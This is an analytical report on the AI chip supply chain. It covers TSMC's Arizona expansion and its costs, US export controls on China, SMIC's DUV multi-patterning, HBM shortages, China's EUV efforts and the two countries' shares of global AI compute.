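| 2020 | $12 billion | One fab |
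| December 2022 | $40 billion | Two fabs |
| 2024 | $65 billion | Three fabs |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | Six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | Four more fabs or packaging plants |

When TSMC began its fifth fab on 4 December 2026, President Trump said the company's planned US investment had risen to $365 billion. TSMC said afterwards that it was still $265 billion, according to People News' *川普喊3650億美元、首批1.4奈米美製 台積電揭真實布局*. TSMC has not yet spent most of this money. The $265 billion is more than four times what TSMC expects to invest worldwide in 2026, and even the smaller $165 billion plan runs beyond 2030, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026).

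TSMC's first Arizona fab started volume production in late 2024, as TSMC (2022) had promised. It uses N4, a version of the 5-nanometre process. The second fab was due to make 3-nanometre chips in 2026 but is now due to start in the third quarter of 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026). That is almost five years after 3-nanometre production began in Taiwan. A year later, Nvidia expects to be moving to a 1.6-nanometre process for Feynman, the chip family after Rubin.

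TSMC began building its third Arizona fab in spring 2025, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (2025), and its fourth a year later. The first fab took three to four years from the start of construction to volume production, and the second will take nearly five. At that pace, the fifth would start production around 2030 or 2031.

Arizona's output is useful but still small. Mint reports that Apple said at the December ceremony that the site would make more than 100 million chips for it in 2026. If each chip is about a square centimetre, making them would take about 15,000 wafers a month. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines alone could process more than ten times as many wafers a month in the second quarter.

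### What it costs to build in America

An executive at Exyte, which builds fabs, has said that a fab costs about twice as much to build in the United States as in Taiwan. The machines cost much the same everywhere, however, and they account for most of the price of a fab. If the building is 30% of the total and costs twice as much, the whole fab costs 30% more. Depreciation on the $28 billion fab that IBS describes would rise from $9,300 a wafer to about $12,100. A one-gigawatt data centre needs 55,000 leading-edge wafers, so its owner would pay

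55,000 × $2,800 ≈ $150 million

more, or 0.3% of the $50 billion that the data centre costs. Higher American wages would add to this, but AI companies could easily afford the difference. The time it takes to build is a more serious obstacle.

The US government has paid only part of the extra cost directly. TSMC received up to $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories. Not counting tax credits, the grants equal about 10% of the $65 billion plan they supported and 2.5% of today's plan. TSMC started the first fab before Congress passed the law, so the grants cannot fully explain its decision to build in America. The company says demand from American customers led to the latest expansion. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump touts his tariffs at TSMC Arizona expansion*, Trump credits his tariffs, which he says fall to zero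 for companies that manufacture in America. Customer demand and tariffs probably both contributed, but it is hard to tell how much each did.

### What still comes from Asia

TSMC started work on its first Arizona packaging plant only in April 2026. Until it opens, wafers from Arizona have to go to Taiwan for packaging, so a blockade of Taiwan would leave them unfinished. Even with the plant running, the chips would still need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and South Korean companies have nearly 80% of that market.

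Other companies could fill some of the gaps. Intel makes leading-edge chips in Arizona and does advanced packaging in New Mexico, and Mint reports that the packaging shortage gives it a chance to win customers. Samsung has built a leading-edge fab in Texas, where Elon Musk also plans to build his Terafab chip factory. TSMC is considering a $22.6 billion fab in Texas but has told officials that a property tax cut would be a deciding factor.

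The US trade deal with Taiwan in January 2026 provides for $250 billion of direct investment by Taiwanese companies and another $250 billion to bring parts of the supply chain other than fabs to America. Even if these promises are kept, the machines and many of the materials would still come from Europe and Japan.

### The controls on China

The United States and its allies restrict China's access to finished AI chips, to memory and to the machines that make both.

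| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The Netherlands blocks the sale of an EUV machine to China; the US restricts sales to Huawei |
| 2022 | The US restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment |
| 2023 | The Netherlands restricts some immersion DUV machines |
| December 2024 | The US restricts exports of HBM |
| 2026 | The US opens the way to some sales of Nvidia's H200; Congress considers tighter rules on machines |

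These rules leave large gaps. China can still import many models of immersion DUV machines, the best type it can buy, which print through a thin layer of water to sharpen the pattern. Chinese fabs had about 343 of these machines by early 2026, according to a think-tank estimate in Segye Ilbo's *美 제재 중인데… ASML은 어떻게 중국 매출을 2배로 불렸을까?*. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales this year. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, could stop ASML from exporting these machines to China because they contain American parts.

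Chinese companies have also got around the rules. Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC in 2024 through another company, Sophgo. Chinese companies can rent advanced American chips over the internet, and *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reports that no customer caps apply to these rentals.

### How SMIC makes advanced chips without EUV

SMIC, China's largest foundry, prints fine patterns with DUV light by exposing the same layer several times. In theory, the smallest distance between neighbouring lines that a machine can print in one exposure is

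λ ÷ (2 × NA),

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. An immersion DUV machine has a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35, which gives about 71 nanometres. A standard EUV machine, at 13.5 nanometres and 0.33, gives about 20.

The finest wires in SMIC's newest process, N+3, are 32.5 nanometres apart, according to a SemiAnalysis study described in Cnews.cz's *Čínská čipová technologie sílí*. Two DUV exposures, with the second pattern shifted to fall between the lines of the first, would reach about 36 nanometres at best. SMIC therefore probably uses at least four exposures, so each of these layers takes at least four times as long on the machine as it would with one exposure. The exposures also have to line up, and small errors ruin chips.

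N+3 fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's 6-nanometre process but only half as many as the 3-nanometre process Nvidia uses for Rubin. TrendForce reported in 2025 that wafers from SMIC's 5-nanometre process might cost up to 50% more than TSMC's, with a yield as low as 33%. If TSMC's yield is 70%, each working die would cost SMIC

1.5 × 70 ÷ 33 ≈ 3.2 times as much.

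These figures come from investors, not from SMIC, and they described a process still in development, so the true cost could be quite different.

Defects reduce yield most for large chips, such as those used for AI. In an example from Epoch AI, a phone chip of 137 square millimetres has a yield of 70%. With the same density of defects, a die of 400 square millimetres would yield 35% and one of 665 square millimetres 18%. This probably explains why Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, went from two 665-square-millimetre dies in its Ascend 910C to two of about 400 square millimetres in the newer Ascend 950. Many of the larger dies came from TSMC, and Huawei now relies much more on SMIC.

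Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only 1.5 million Ascend AI chips a year, because memory is even scarcer than SMIC's manufacturing capacity. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. If Huawei used a fifth of those, with 140 dies per wafer and a 35% yield, it would have enough dies for about 3.5 million Ascend chips a year. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) instead describes SMIC's limited capacity as the most immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips.

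### Why memory is a second obstacle

Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the export controls of December 2024 took effect. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. China's own producers, mainly CXMT, are only beginning to make HBM in large quantities. The table shows where Epoch AI thinks Huawei is getting the memory for its 2026 chips.

| Chip | Source of memory | Number |
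|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, similar to that in phones | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only about one chip in six has Chinese HBM. Half of them use slower memory, which is adequate for reading a prompt but less suitable for writing the answer. The numbers for smuggled memory are especially uncertain because Epoch AI infers them from the revenue of two distributors.

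All 1.5 million chips together equal about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the computing power that Nvidia will produce in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The reason for the gap changes over that time:

2026: 73 times the usable HBM × 2.7 times the computing power per gigabyte ≈ 200

2028: 11 times the usable HBM × 9 times the computing power per gigabyte ≈ 100

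China's memory supply should therefore improve quickly, but Nvidia's chips will do much more computing with each gigabyte. Huawei's output compares better with Nvidia's when measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for running agents, but it would still reach only about 3% of Nvidia's in 2028.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would make only 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, even if China expanded HBM production 18-fold between 2026 and 2030. Nvidia should make nearly 100 million in 2028. Huawei plans to stack processor dies on top of each other to make up for SMIC's older process, but the first Ascend chip built this way is due in 2030.

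### Progress on a Chinese EUV machine

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) gives the most detailed account of China's attempt to build an EUV lithography machine, though it relies on anonymous sources. Former ASML engineers finished a prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025, using some components from old ASML machines. It produces EUV light but had not made a working chip by December 2025. The government aims to produce the first chips in 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. The main difficulty is making mirrors as good as those from Zeiss.

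In autumn 2026 a Chinese start-up showed its own EUV light source, which produces just over 15 watts. Commercial machines need hundreds of watts, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026). Exposing a layer would take more than 30 times as long as with a 500-watt source. Experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) suspect that such announcements are partly meant to attract funding and to persuade the US that its controls are useless.

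Working chips from a prototype would still be far from mass production. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and customers sold the first chips made with its machines in 2019. China can learn from ASML's solutions, so it should need less time. Forecasts for Chinese machines in large-scale use nevertheless differ widely:

| Forecaster | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| UBS | 2028 to 2031 | Unlikely before 2036 |
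| AI Futures Project | Mid-2030s | Late 2030s |

The UBS dates come from TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). According to ifeng's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026), ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in November that China's chip technology was 10 to 15 years behind. The AI Futures Project notes that he gave the same range in 2024, so by his estimate China has not narrowed the gap in two years.

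Chinese DUV machines would matter sooner, because they would let SMIC add 7-nanometre capacity without buying machines from ASML. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, estimates that China will make about 5 immersion DUV machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with ASML's 130 a year. China is much stronger in other equipment, such as etching machines.

### How much compute China has

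China has about 11.5% of the world's AI compute measured by electrical power but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, according to Europe 2031. The shares differ because the chips in China do less with each watt:

(5 ÷ 11.5) ÷ (95 ÷ 88.5) ≈ 0.4,

or about 40% as much arithmetic per watt as chips elsewhere. The 5% may be too low. In October Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that about 10% of all AI compute since 2022 had gone to China, including the chips that China makes itself. Smuggling makes any such count uncertain.

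China's share will probably shrink if it has to rely on its own chips. Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese AI chip production by computing power, so the whole country should make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. That would be about 3% of world sales if they grow 2.5-fold this year.

The gap is also large for single sites. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, 1.7 times its current capacity. If the capacity of the world's largest site keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow more than fourfold in that time.

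### What Chinese companies achieve with it

Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than you would expect from these numbers. Kimi K2.6, for example, matched GPT-5 within about nine months of GPT-5's release. This is partly because Chinese developers learn from other companies' models and use efficient methods and smuggled or rented Nvidia chips. A shortage of compute seems to limit how many people and agents China can serve more than it limits the quality of its best model.

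Huawei's chips have been more successful at running models than at training them. DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*.

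China may also be getting better at training models on its own chips. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China examines this claim in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. If each chip is half as fast as an H100 and ran at 30% of full speed for two months, the training run would have used about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is twice as much as GPT-4 took but less than a tenth of what Grok 4 took. The claim is therefore plausible, but it does not show that China can train the largest models on its own chips.

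### Whether controls slow China or hasten its independence

Export controls have slowed China's chip industry. Reuters' sources inside the EUV project say the controls held back Huawei's production of advanced chips, and they are also the direct cause of the older process and the lack of HBM. Relaxing them would make a large difference. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that, until at least 2028, three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself in a year. Epoch AI's figures support this, since an H200 performs about as many operations as an H100 and Huawei would make only about a million H100-equivalents from Chinese memory in 2028.

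ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the tighter controls in the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines, according to Global Times' *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*. Fouquet says that Chinese customers have little reason to develop replacements as long as they can buy from ASML. The company would lose a lot of business under the act, but other evidence supports its argument. Chinese technology executives surveyed in June planned to raise the local share of their spending on AI chips from 30% to 46% within a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. SMIC also went from using 68% of its capacity in early 2023 to 94% in the second quarter of 2026, but this is weaker evidence because SMIC said the latest surge came mostly from chips other than processors and GPUs.

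Export controls can slow China now and also hasten its independence. Suppose they lead China to mass-produce chips with its own EUV machines in 2036 instead of 2040. China would gain four years of independence, but by then it would have been short of advanced chips for well over a decade. Whether this helps the United States overall depends mostly on how much AI matters in the meantime.

The trade-off is less favourable for DUV machines. Chinese replacements may be only a few years away, and a ban would push SMIC to buy early models and help their makers improve them. But in the short run, China could not replace its imports with five machines a year. The MATCH Act would therefore probably hold back Chinese chip output for several years, but also shorten how long such a ban has any effect.

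### Whether it matters who makes the chips

Some people doubt that the location of chip production matters much. A company anywhere can buy tokens or rent chips over the internet, so the benefits of AI go mainly to those who use it well. Countries that used oil to build industries often gained more from it than the countries that pumped it. If Chinese factories adopted AI agents faster than American factories did, China could gain more from American chips than the United States did. New fabs also take too long to build to have much effect on who leads in AI before about 2030.

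This argument works well in peacetime, when companies want to sell to as many customers as possible, but it fails in a war or under an embargo. A country that owns its chips can keep using them for years after deliveries stop, while one that rents them can lose access in a day. Governments also want to run military and intelligence systems on computers they control. Even in peacetime, a seller short of chips may serve its own customers first.

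### A domestic fab and a domestic chain

No country has a complete domestic supply chain for leading-edge chips. A country with a fab can make processors as long as other countries send it machines, memory and materials. A complete domestic chain would let it keep making finished AI chips if those deliveries stopped.

| Step | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 5-nanometre family at TSMC, with 3-nanometre due in 2027; Intel's own chips | 5- to 7-nanometre class at SMIC |
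| HBM | Mostly from South Korean companies | Production just beginning |
| Advanced packaging | Intel; TSMC's first plant under construction | Large industry, with many imported tools |
| Lithography machines | From ASML | Mostly from ASML, and only DUV |

The United States can rely on allies for much of what it lacks, so for most purposes it needs only a supply chain that works without Taiwan. It would have one if, for a whole year, Nvidia could get a large share of its chips made from American wafers, with memory and packaging from outside Taiwan. Progress should be measured by the number of finished AI chips that never pass through Taiwan, not by the number of wafers made in Arizona.

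China has to prepare for losing nearly all foreign suppliers. When analysts took apart an Ascend 910C, they found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. If Huawei's output is still rising in 2028 and the chips it sells contain only Chinese dies and memory, China will be able to make AI chips without foreign components. For China to show that it has a domestic supply chain, SMIC would also have to expand production with Chinese lithography machines and keep its yields up for a year or more without parts or service from ASML.
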